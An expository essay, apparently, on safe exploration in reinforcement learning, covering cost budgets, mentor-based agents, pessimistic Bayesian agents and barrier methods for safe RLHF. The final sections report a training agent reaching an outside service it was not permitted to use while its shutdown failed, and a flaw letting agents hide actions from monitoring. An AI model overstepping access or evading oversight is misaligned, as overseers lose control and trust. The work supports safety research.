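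Even 1.45 billion is optimistic. The margin is

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / σ₀

With four state variables, episodes of 50 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires ζ to be 0.00002. For φ to be as low as 3 at that distance, the GP's standard deviation would have to be below about 0.0003 before learning starts. A user with less accurate prior knowledge would need a larger φ and far more versions.

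Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a conservative worst case and say that far fewer versions are enough in practice. This is plausible, because a policy can be safe even if no version is close to the truth everywhere. It is enough that one version predicts a cost for that policy at least as high as the true cost. But the theorem does not establish how often a set of 30 random versions includes one that does.

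In the GP experiments, SBSRL stayed within the budget on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks in all five runs. A version that checked only the GP's average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks, which is good evidence for taking uncertainty into account. The main experiments also drew a new random prediction at every step instead of keeping 30 fixed versions of the dynamics, a shortcut that Vignola and colleagues say their theory does not cover either.

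The neural version of SBSRL ran on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task. It stayed within the budget throughout and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. It was compared with SOOPER and with MBPO, which takes no extra caution about uncertainty and exceeded the budget on some tasks. Four of SOOPER's six authors also worked on SBSRL, so the comparison probably used SOOPER properly.

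SBSRL also learned to drive the real race car, in three runs of 75 episodes each. The cost budget was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs.

### When neural networks agree on the wrong answer

All three safety theorems require calibrated intervals. In the proofs, these intervals come from a GP with a known norm bound. The large experiments with SOOPER and SBSRL instead use an ensemble of neural networks that learn from the same data but start with different random weights. The standard deviation of the networks' predictions serves as the uncertainty σ.

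Suppose five networks predict that a car will slide 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 centimetres in a fast turn. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.07 centimetres. If the car actually slides 12 centimetres because its tyres lose grip, the confidence multiplier would have to be about 28 for the interval to include that distance. The estimated uncertainty would be almost zero, so SOOPER's switching rule could let the learned policy take the turn.

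With a typical kernel, a GP's standard deviation returns to its prior value far from the data. Neural networks don't guarantee this, and those in an ensemble may all extend the same pattern into a region where it no longer holds. A user can recalibrate the ensemble by comparing its intervals with held-out data and widening them where necessary. But this data usually comes from places where the agent has already driven safely, so it cannot show whether the intervals hold elsewhere, or confirm that the norm bound B is large enough.

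Wendl and colleagues say that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments. Vignola and colleagues are more cautious, calling their neural version an "empirical heuristic" that the theorems do not cover and noting that a neural ensemble may not contain any model close to the true dynamics. On the cart-pole task, five networks were enough to stay within the budget, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward.

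The experiments suggest that ensembles work well when the agent starts with a good backup policy or plenty of data, but they include too few independent runs to establish a small δ. Even if none of SOOPER's five runs on the real car had exceeded the budget, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. For SBSRL's three runs, the corresponding limit is 63%. The 25 simulated runs per task would lower the limit to about 11% if they were independent, but all 25 used the same recorded data, and each group of five started from the same pre-trained model.

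### Safety in every state, without resets

Wendl and colleagues name two open problems in the theory: constraints that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning from a single trajectory without resets. Vignola and colleagues list nearly the same two problems.

A very small budget can partly replace a constraint on states. If every collision counts as 1, limiting the chance of any collision in 75 episodes to 5% requires a budget of about 0.0007 per episode. The estimate in SOOPER's switching rule would then have to be accurate to less than a thousandth of a collision, or the robot would always run the backup policy.

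Resets are harder to do without. Someone has to put the car back at the start after each episode, which Vignola and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice. But SOOPER needs resets because its backup policy, once it takes over, stays in control until the episode ends. On a single trajectory with no resets, the first switch to the backup policy would end the agent's exploration.

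## Irreversible mistakes and the right to ask for help

SOOPER's backup policy stays in control until someone resets the system, whereas a mentor takes over only briefly. The agent asks what to do in the current state, carries out the answer and goes back to acting on its own, so it can keep learning on a single trajectory. The mentor could be a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot or the backup driver in an autonomous car. Theoretical work on such agents usually defines unsafe behavior as a mistake that nobody can undo, and uses neither a safety threshold nor a safe seed set.

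Part of the case for a mentor comes from a theorem about agents that explore alone.

### The explorer that tries everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, meaning roughly any world a computer program could simulate. This includes worlds in which the agent never sees the same state twice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average future reward, with later rewards counting less, so a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on.

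An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to 0 with probability 1. A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater meets this lenient standard, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment (the "No Heaven Assumption"). Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction.

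Suppose a rover often passes the same ledge but, after driving over it three times without damage, never does so again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth drive over the ledge, then gives the maximum reward forever. The rover has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. Each time it passes the ledge in the second environment, it could get a value of 1 by driving over it, but its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The rover is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

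The argument works for any number of drives, so an asymptotically optimal rover drives over the ledge infinitely often. If each drive has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving all of them is 0. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose gap from optimal performance shrinks only on average.

### Does inaccessible mean incapacitated?

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that advanced agents in the real world normally have the means to destroy themselves, and that an agent that lost all of them would lose most of its other abilities too. They note that staff at psychiatric hospitals know even a pen can be dangerous. They concede that the term does not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

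The word can mislead for physical agents too. If someone builds a fence along the ledge and removes all other dangers, destruction becomes inaccessible, but the rover can still do its job. Destruction also counts as inaccessible if it merely becomes rarer. Suppose engineers keep strengthening the rover, so that the nth drive over the ledge destroys it with probability 1/(n + 1)² and nothing else can destroy it. Then no fixed ε works for all drives, and the rover has a 50% chance of surviving infinitely many of them. The theorem thus leaves room for a curious agent to survive, but an agent that meets this standard of optimality cannot leave a lasting danger untried.

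The standard is demanding because it covers every computable environment. The proof requires an agent that treats as a real possibility a world where driving over a ledge for the fourth time leads to permanent bliss. SafeMDP's kernel and norm bound exclude such worlds. A Bayesian agent, which assigns each possible world a probability and updates it with experience, may judge such worlds too unlikely to justify the risk.

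Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. At the start, trying the second action once is worth about 0.59 in expectation, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent keeps taking the 0.5 and never learns whether the second action would eventually pay.

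Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal, but its behaviour seems reasonable. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker goal: doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. It starts with finite uncertainty, so the probability that it asks falls to 0 over time. In the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the actions it chooses itself have no such protection, because it may misjudge an unfamiliar state.

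Mentee was tested on a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and a trapped agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor had access to the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help in about 7% of steps.

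### Why occasional questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the avoidance of catastrophe the agent's only goal. At each step, the agent observes an input x, such as a medical scan, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, the probability that it causes no catastrophe at this step if none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

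(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

where both products use the same inputs. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps. A mentor with a risk of one in a million per step gets through it with probability 99.0%, and an agent with a risk of one in 100,000 with probability 90.5%, so the regret is 0.085. This measure is joint over the whole run. An ordinary sum of payoffs would differ by only 0.09 out of 10,000 and make the two look almost equal.

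The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It has to transfer what the mentor did in one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume a constant L such that

| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Under local generalisation, copying the mentor's answer from a similar input may be wrong, but the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

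Even with this assumption, if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks for help shrinks to 0 as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. The mentor in this worst case is perfectly safe, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe on a long run.

The proof uses two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1, a range it divides into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The other is safe at the section's edges, but its payoff dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions have a payoff of 1 at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without breaking the similarity assumption. The learner therefore can't use an answer from one section to infer which action is safe in another.

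Suppose the run has a million steps, the agent may ask 1,000 times, L is 1, and there are 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question. The agent can only guess there, so it is wrong in about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Catastrophe is almost certain even though no single action has a risk above 1 in 20,000, because the agent keeps taking small risks that it cannot learn to avoid.

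The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 60% chance of survival. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could learn all the answers by asking once in each.

### Mentors an agent can learn from

The construction depends on a mentor whose answers follow no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class is learnable in the standard sense of learning theory.

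One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the policies in the class can assign every possible combination of two actions. Consider drivers who each brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, which differs from driver to driver. At a single obstacle distance, some drivers brake and others don't, but given two distances, no driver brakes at the larger one and not at the smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit as runs get longer.

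A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in a small range. If an adversary chooses each input exactly, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. The braking rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing distances between those the agent already knows about.

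Their algorithm gives each policy in an approximate version of the class a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this policy recommends.
2. It finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor gave that action as the answer. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor.
3. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

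In a small random share of steps, the agent asks the mentor regardless of similarity and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. This part, a version of a standard method called Hedge, keeps mistakes rare. The similarity check limits the harm from each mistake, since the agent acts on its own only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation.

The values below are the main terms of the bounds for one-dimensional inputs and L = 1, without constants or logarithms.

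| Steps in the run | Largest distance without asking | Mistakes | Total added risk | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The longer run has a lower total risk because the algorithm sets the similarity threshold based on the run's planned length. Within any one run, the risk still accumulates with each step. The logarithm alone raises the bound for the million-step run from 1% to about 14%.

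The algorithm does not need to know L, unlike LoSBO, which can make a catastrophic mistake if L is wrong. But the bound on risk is proportional to L, so a user who doesn't know L can say that the risk will eventually vanish, though not how large it is in a given run. The user also cannot choose a failure probability δ in advance.

### Three reductions to an irreversible world

In that model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs. This is too generous if the agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent that drives into a crater would have no further regret as long as it behaved there as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state in an MDP and compares their total rewards. The MDP may have infinitely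 many states, including some from which there is no way back.

The proof turns this problem into easier ones in three steps, called reductions. For example, suppose a run lasts a million steps, each state is described by a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the class of policies is one for which a learner that sees every answer makes at most 5 mistakes.

1. The first reduction makes do with fewer answers. The agent asks at random in about 32,000 steps and runs the ordinary learner on those steps only. The agent gets one answer per 32 steps or so, and the bound on mistakes grows by the same factor, from 5 to about 158.
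2. The second reduction adds the similarity check, with a threshold of 0.001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of at most 0.16. The check itself requires a few thousand more questions.
3. The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that an agent whose total added risk is at most R in every problem of the second kind loses at most about R in reward per step, compared with the mentor.

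The last reduction is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in a particular world does not usually earn a high reward. For example, a parked car avoids nearly all crashes but takes no one anywhere. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into two parts. One part comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor in the states the agent visits, and the other comes from visiting worse states than the mentor would.

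The second part is harder to bound. The agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the bound on added risk holds for all payoff functions that satisfy the similarity assumption. The probability of moving into any given set of states is one such function, so the bound also limits how much the agent's probability of being in that set can differ from the mentor's. If the difference is at most R at each step and rewards are at most 1, the agent loses at most R in reward per step from being in worse states.

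An average loss of 0.16 per step is large if the maximum reward is 1. With ten billion steps, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.016 per step, and the agent asks the mentor for help in about 0.3% of steps. Suppose the mentor gets a reward of 1 at every step and a trap gives 0 forever. The chance that the agent falls into a trap in the first half of the run is then at most about 3%, because each such fall loses at least half the total reward. A fall near the end loses little reward, so this argument doesn't rule it out.

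According to Plaut and colleagues, two earlier papers obtained regret guarantees for irreversible MDPs with a mentor, but only when the number of states is finite, so that the agent can eventually ask about every state. The 2025 result doesn't require finitely many states. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal either, but the agent is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

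*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a Bayesian approach that does not need a distance between states. The agent has a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. It selects worlds in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a level β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result across the selected worlds is best.

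| World | Probability | Value of the shortcut | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.07 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only world A and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also considers world B, where the shortcut is worthless, and takes the road. With β = 0.98, it considers all three worlds, so the worst case is 0 whatever it does, and it asks the mentor. The agent also asks when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could do much better. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks.

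The safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the final action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of a doom world, which is identical to the true world until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the doom world less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the doom world stays among those the agent considers, and any policy that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers something else or asks.

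This proof resembles the one about curiosity, in which the agent has to try every untried action because it might lead to very high reward. The difference is that the agent now stays away because the action might lead to disaster.

The guarantee is a single bound covering the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to define the event or even recognise it when it occurs. But the agent's list must contain both the true world and the doom world, and w is generally unknown. If w is one in a million, a failure probability of 5% requires a β of 0.99999995. For any fixed β, the theorem gives no protection against events whose doom worlds start with a probability below 1 − β. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period can raise the probability of the true world, but it does not change the doom world's probability relative to the true world's.

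The exception for the mentor also limits the guarantee. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often, so an observer who tests whether the coin is fair will eventually become 99% certain that it isn't. This happens with probability 1 at any level of pessimism. If the theorem covers this event, then with β close to 1, the mentor usually makes the choice that takes the observer to 99%. The agent can thus bring an event close to happening and leave the last step to a mentor who doesn't notice. A trustworthy mentor would have to avoid dangerous final steps even in situations that the mentor alone would never have reached.

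Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealisation. It can be computed in practice only for very simple lists of worlds, and its performance results are only asymptotic.

### Learning when to do nothing

A mentor may not be available. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The agent can instead commit to an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It has a known Lipschitz constant L and is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input. Inputs farther from the origin are less familiar. An agent that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

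Their first impossibility result is that if the average distance of the inputs is infinite, some reward function gives infinite expected regret to every agent that always commits on the first step. For example, suppose the probability that an input is at least r away is 1/r, for any r above 1. Half the inputs are within a distance of 2, but the remote ones make the average infinite. If the reward falls by 1 per unit of distance, the expected loss from the first step is also infinite.

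The second result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. In one world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the other, it gives −999. An agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. The agent can't safely observe anything that distinguishes the two worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per step approaches zero as runs of this kind get longer.

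Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around the origin. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful. SafeMDP, by contrast, enters a state only after the data show that it is safe. The trusted region limits the damage from a mistake because the reward can't fall below −L times the distance from the origin. For a million steps and L = 1, the region has a radius of about 14, so one mistake loses at most about 14 points.

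If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to 0, but it can do so slowly. With the distribution from the first result, about 7% of inputs lie outside the trusted region in a run of a million steps, and 3.6% still do in a run of a trillion.

This guarantee covers average reward rather than safety in every state. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single loss in their model becomes negligible if the run is long enough, so no mistake is irreparable in the way a trap is. The guarantee also requires abstaining to be safe at every step. That is plausible for a program that reads medical scans and can leave one to a doctor, but a helicopter in flight can't do nothing.

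### What a mentor costs

All mentor-based guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with no regret may have the same chance. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. The real race car that SOOPER drove received 60 commands per second, which is too fast for a person to answer.

The mentor has an easier task than a supervisor who watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter argue that people may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as dangerous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Asking what the mentor would do doesn't require the mentor to recognise such a sequence.

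The similarity assumption is harder to meet. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would let the agent copy the wrong answer, so the measure has to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, but it must know that distance exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Without the assumption, any mistake could be fatal, and they prove that an agent cannot avoid all mistakes even with a learnable class of policies.

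The number of questions also grows steeply with the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows how long a run must be before the main term of the 2025 bound limits questions to 1% of steps.

| Dimensions | Steps in the run | Questions | Duration at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 1 million | 3 years |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 3 trillion years |
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴² | 3 × 10³⁶ years |

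These are upper limits, and an agent whose states stay in a small part of the space would need far fewer questions. But there is little experimental evidence of how such agents behave. Mentee's experiment used a grid of 100 cells and a mentor who knew every trap, and Liaw and Plaut add only some numerical simulations of abstention. Plaut and colleagues say that their own algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because computing the approximate class of policies requires a lot of computation. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor's answers would not have to cover the whole space.

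## Training language models under a safety constraint

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, people judge responses after the model has written them, whereas a mentor tells an agent what to do before it acts. Evaluators see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers usually fit a reward model to these judgments and then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward.

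A model trained only to be helpful may also help with harmful requests. Safe-RLHF, a 2023 variant of RLHF, addresses this by treating training as a constrained MDP, in which the policy should be as helpful as possible while its average harmlessness stays at or above a threshold. Many algorithms for this problem penalize violations and increase the penalty while the policy is violating the constraint. Because the penalty increases only after a violation, the policy can violate the constraint many times during training.

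*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the algorithm runs during training to meet every constraint. This includes the slightly altered policies it runs only to find out which changes would help.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into measurements

The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, has no reward model and never sees a score. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that an evaluator prefers response B to response A with probability

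1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is B's score minus A's. If 73% of evaluators prefer B, the difference is about 1. The same formula works for a single response if evaluators say whether it is harmless enough. If 62% say yes, the response is about 0.49 above the threshold. Averaging over many responses gives the policy's margin, which is its average harmlessness minus the threshold.

One iteration has four steps:

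1. The algorithm runs the current policy on a batch of prompts and asks evaluators whether each response is harmless enough. It subtracts an allowance for error to get a lower limit on each margin.
2. For some of the prompts, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates a second response. Evaluators say which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless.
3. From these comparisons, it estimates which change to the parameters would improve the policy most.
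4. It makes that change, but keeps the step short enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

Both responses in a pair use the same random seed, so they are identical until the altered policy produces a different word. This removes much of the random variation from the comparison. Each pair also has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all pairs in an iteration, which gives the right answer on average but can be far off in any single iteration, and one bad step is enough to violate the safety constraint.

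### The log barrier

The algorithm maximises

average helpfulness + η · Σ ln(margin)

where the sum runs over the constraints and η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches 0, so it acts as a barrier at the boundary. The table shows its effect for one constraint with η = 0.1. The last column gives the barrier's push away from the boundary, in helpfulness per unit of margin.

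| Margin | Barrier term | Push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.46 | 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.69 | 100 |

Suppose a change to the policy adds one unit of helpfulness per unit of margin used. The algorithm keeps making the change until the margin falls to 0.1, where the push away from the boundary is also 1. With a smaller η, it would get closer to the boundary and gain more helpfulness, but it would have to measure the margin more accurately.

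The barrier alone does not prevent a violation, because a long step could jump right over it. The length of each step is therefore at most

a / (√(M · a) + 2b)

Here a is a lower bound on the margin, b is an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the chosen direction, and M bounds how fast that rate can change. With a = 0.4, b = 1 and M = 10, the step is at most 0.1 long and reduces the margin by at most 0.15. With a = 0.1 and the same b and M, the step is at most 0.033 long and reduces the margin by at most 0.039.

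Chen and colleagues prove that the margins stay above a fixed minimum, because once a margin is small enough, the barrier's push outweighs any gain in helpfulness. Repeated halving would never bring a margin to 0, but without this minimum it could make the margin too small to measure.

Log barriers are an old tool for problems with known constraints. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) applied them to unknown constraints, using an algorithm that starts from a safe point and can only measure the constraints with noise. Its step size was at most a / (2L), where L is a Lipschitz constant, so a large L shortens every step, as in LoSBO.

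*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) replaces L with the measured slope b and the bound M, the rule ZO-LBPG uses. Its algorithm, LB-SGD, needs no grid of settings. The bound on the number of measurements it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, whereas SafeOpt's can grow exponentially. But LB-SGD generally finds only a setting that no small change would improve, and halving the permitted error ε multiplies its measurement bound by 128.

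### What the theorem covers

With probability at least 1 − Tδ, every policy that ZO-LBPG runs over T iterations has a positive margin on every constraint. Here δ is the chance that the estimates in one iteration are wrong by more than the allowance. By Boole's inequality, the chance of this happening in any of the T iterations is at most Tδ. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, the probability that the guarantee holds is at least 99%. Making δ smaller requires few extra samples, because the number of samples depends on δ only through its logarithm.

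The theorem assumes that:

- the user has a starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin, such as a model fine-tuned on good examples,
- evaluators' answers follow a known formula like the one above,
- the user controls the random seed,
- the user knows how strongly the model's output probabilities can react to a change in its parameters, and
- near the boundary, some change to the parameters would increase all the nearly exhausted margins at once.

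Chen and colleagues need two further technical assumptions to prove that the algorithm also finds a nearly optimal policy.

The smoothness assumption is easier to justify here than for a rover. Two similar responses can differ in harmlessness by any amount, but the policy chooses its responses at random, so a small change in their probabilities changes the average harmlessness only a little. If one response scores 1 and another 0, a small parameter change that raises the probability of the bad one from 5% to 6% lowers the average score only from 0.95 to 0.94. The bound on this change therefore comes from how the model computes its probabilities rather than from a guess about unseen terrain, although a useful bound for a large neural network may still be hard to calculate.

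### Experiments with 18 and 8 parameters

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a method that penalizes violations. Their first test used an artificial problem with 6 states, 3 actions and 3 constraints, and a policy with 18 parameters. They did ten runs of 2,000 iterations at each of two noise levels.

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Training changed only a small add-on with 8 parameters and left the model itself frozen. Each of the three runs lasted 300 iterations. Two other language models scored the responses, and the program simulated the evaluators by drawing 256 random answers per question from those scores.

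| | ZO-LBPG | Method with a price on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem: policies in violation | 0% | 67–69% |
| Artificial problem: worst margin | +0.048 | −0.179 |
| Language model: policies in violation | 0% | 43.5% |
| Language model: worst estimated margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Language model: final helpfulness (ZO-LBPG started at 2.39) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The results are good evidence that the barrier and the short steps work as intended, but the theorem does not apply to these runs. On the artificial problem, with 64 evaluators per question and δ = 0.00001, the paper's formula gives an error allowance of about 1,300 for a total score that cannot exceed 6.7. The starting margins were between 0.26 and 0.52, so the algorithm could not have taken a single step with that allowance.

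The number of judgments required is another obstacle. With one constraint, the language model experiment trains only eight parameters but needs about 524,000 judgments per iteration, or 157 million per run. At ten seconds per judgment, human evaluators would need about 437,000 hours to complete a run.

Larger models would need many more human answers. Chen and colleagues' bound on the number of answers includes a term that grows as d⁵/ε⁷, where d is the number of parameters, so going from 8 to 80 parameters multiplies this term by 100,000. They point out that the leading term, which grows as 1/ε⁸, does not depend on d. Ignoring constants, however, the leading term is the smaller of the two at d = 8 unless ε is below about 1/33,000.

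A developer who cares only about the final model may not need this guarantee. Some of the comparison method's policies met the constraint, and their average helpfulness was 2.86, so the developer could let training violate the constraint and then keep one of those policies. Chen and colleagues reply that people may inspect or even deploy policies from the middle of training.

### A safe average with harmful outputs

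ZO-LBPG's guarantee holds jointly for all the policies in a run, but each constraint limits only an expected value, as in other constrained MDPs. Suppose a harmless response scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and the threshold is 0.9. A policy that gives a harmful response 5% of the time averages 0.95, a margin of 0.05 above the threshold, so it counts as safe. The language model experiment used 1,024 responses per iteration to measure the margin. At a 5% rate, about 51 of them would be harmful, or more than 15,000 over 300 iterations, without violating the constraint as the theorem defines it.

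The average also runs over prompts, so a policy can meet the constraint by being harmless on most prompts even if it is reliably harmful on a few. If one response contains many actions, good scores on some can offset a bad score on another. An agent that takes 99 harmless actions and then deletes a user's files could still have an average score of 0.99.

As with SOOPER's budget, a stricter threshold helps only up to a point. Such a run generates 307,200 responses. To guarantee at most a 5% chance that any of them is harmful, a developer would need every policy in the run, including the starting one, to produce harmful responses at a rate of at most about 1 in 6 million.

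### When the agent can act outside the laboratory

Harmful text does little damage if only evaluators read it, but language models trained as agents run programs and use tools, which can affect other people's systems during training. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI reached an outside service it was not supposed to use, and the automatic shutdown failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. OpenAI's engineers stopped the run by hand, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

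The theorems on safe exploration require a measurable safety function, a measure of distance between situations, a starting set of situations known to be safe and, if nobody resets the system, a way to return to safety. The following comparison of these requirements with the training of language model agents is the author's own analysis.

Developers can measure some dangers by having people or other models score an agent's actions. But a score covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, which is why the drone tuned with SafeOpt crashed despite a satisfactory score. The theorems also assume that measurement noise does not depend on whether the agent's actions are unsafe. If an agent can avoid its monitor, the errors may occur when its actions are unsafe. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's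 internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A useful measure of distance between situations is harder to find for language models than for terrain. SafeMDP can certify a cell because the ground next to it has a similar slope. But two computer commands can differ by one character, and one may list files while the other deletes them. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the distance between successive policies, which is also why their guarantee covers only averages.

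Language model training has a safe seed in a limited sense. An earlier version of the model may have a good safety record, and an agent without tools can do little harm. However, the record comes from earlier tasks, and training changes both how the agent behaves and which situations it encounters.

Developers can return a model to an earlier state exactly by restoring a saved copy, which is a better reset than any robot has, but they can't take back a message sent to an outside service. A sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's actions have no outside effects, keeps those actions reversible as long as the isolation holds. The automatic shutdown is a kind of backup policy, but SOOPER and SafeMPC need one that is known in advance to work, and OpenAI's shutdown failed when it was needed.

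### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, asks for documents and safeguards instead of a theorem. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training and calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

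The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines in more detail. Developers should:

- check the training data, both by hand and with AI agents, so that training does not reward cheating,
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested,
- attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run, and close any gaps they find,
- keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter, and
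- monitor runs live, with a system that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically.

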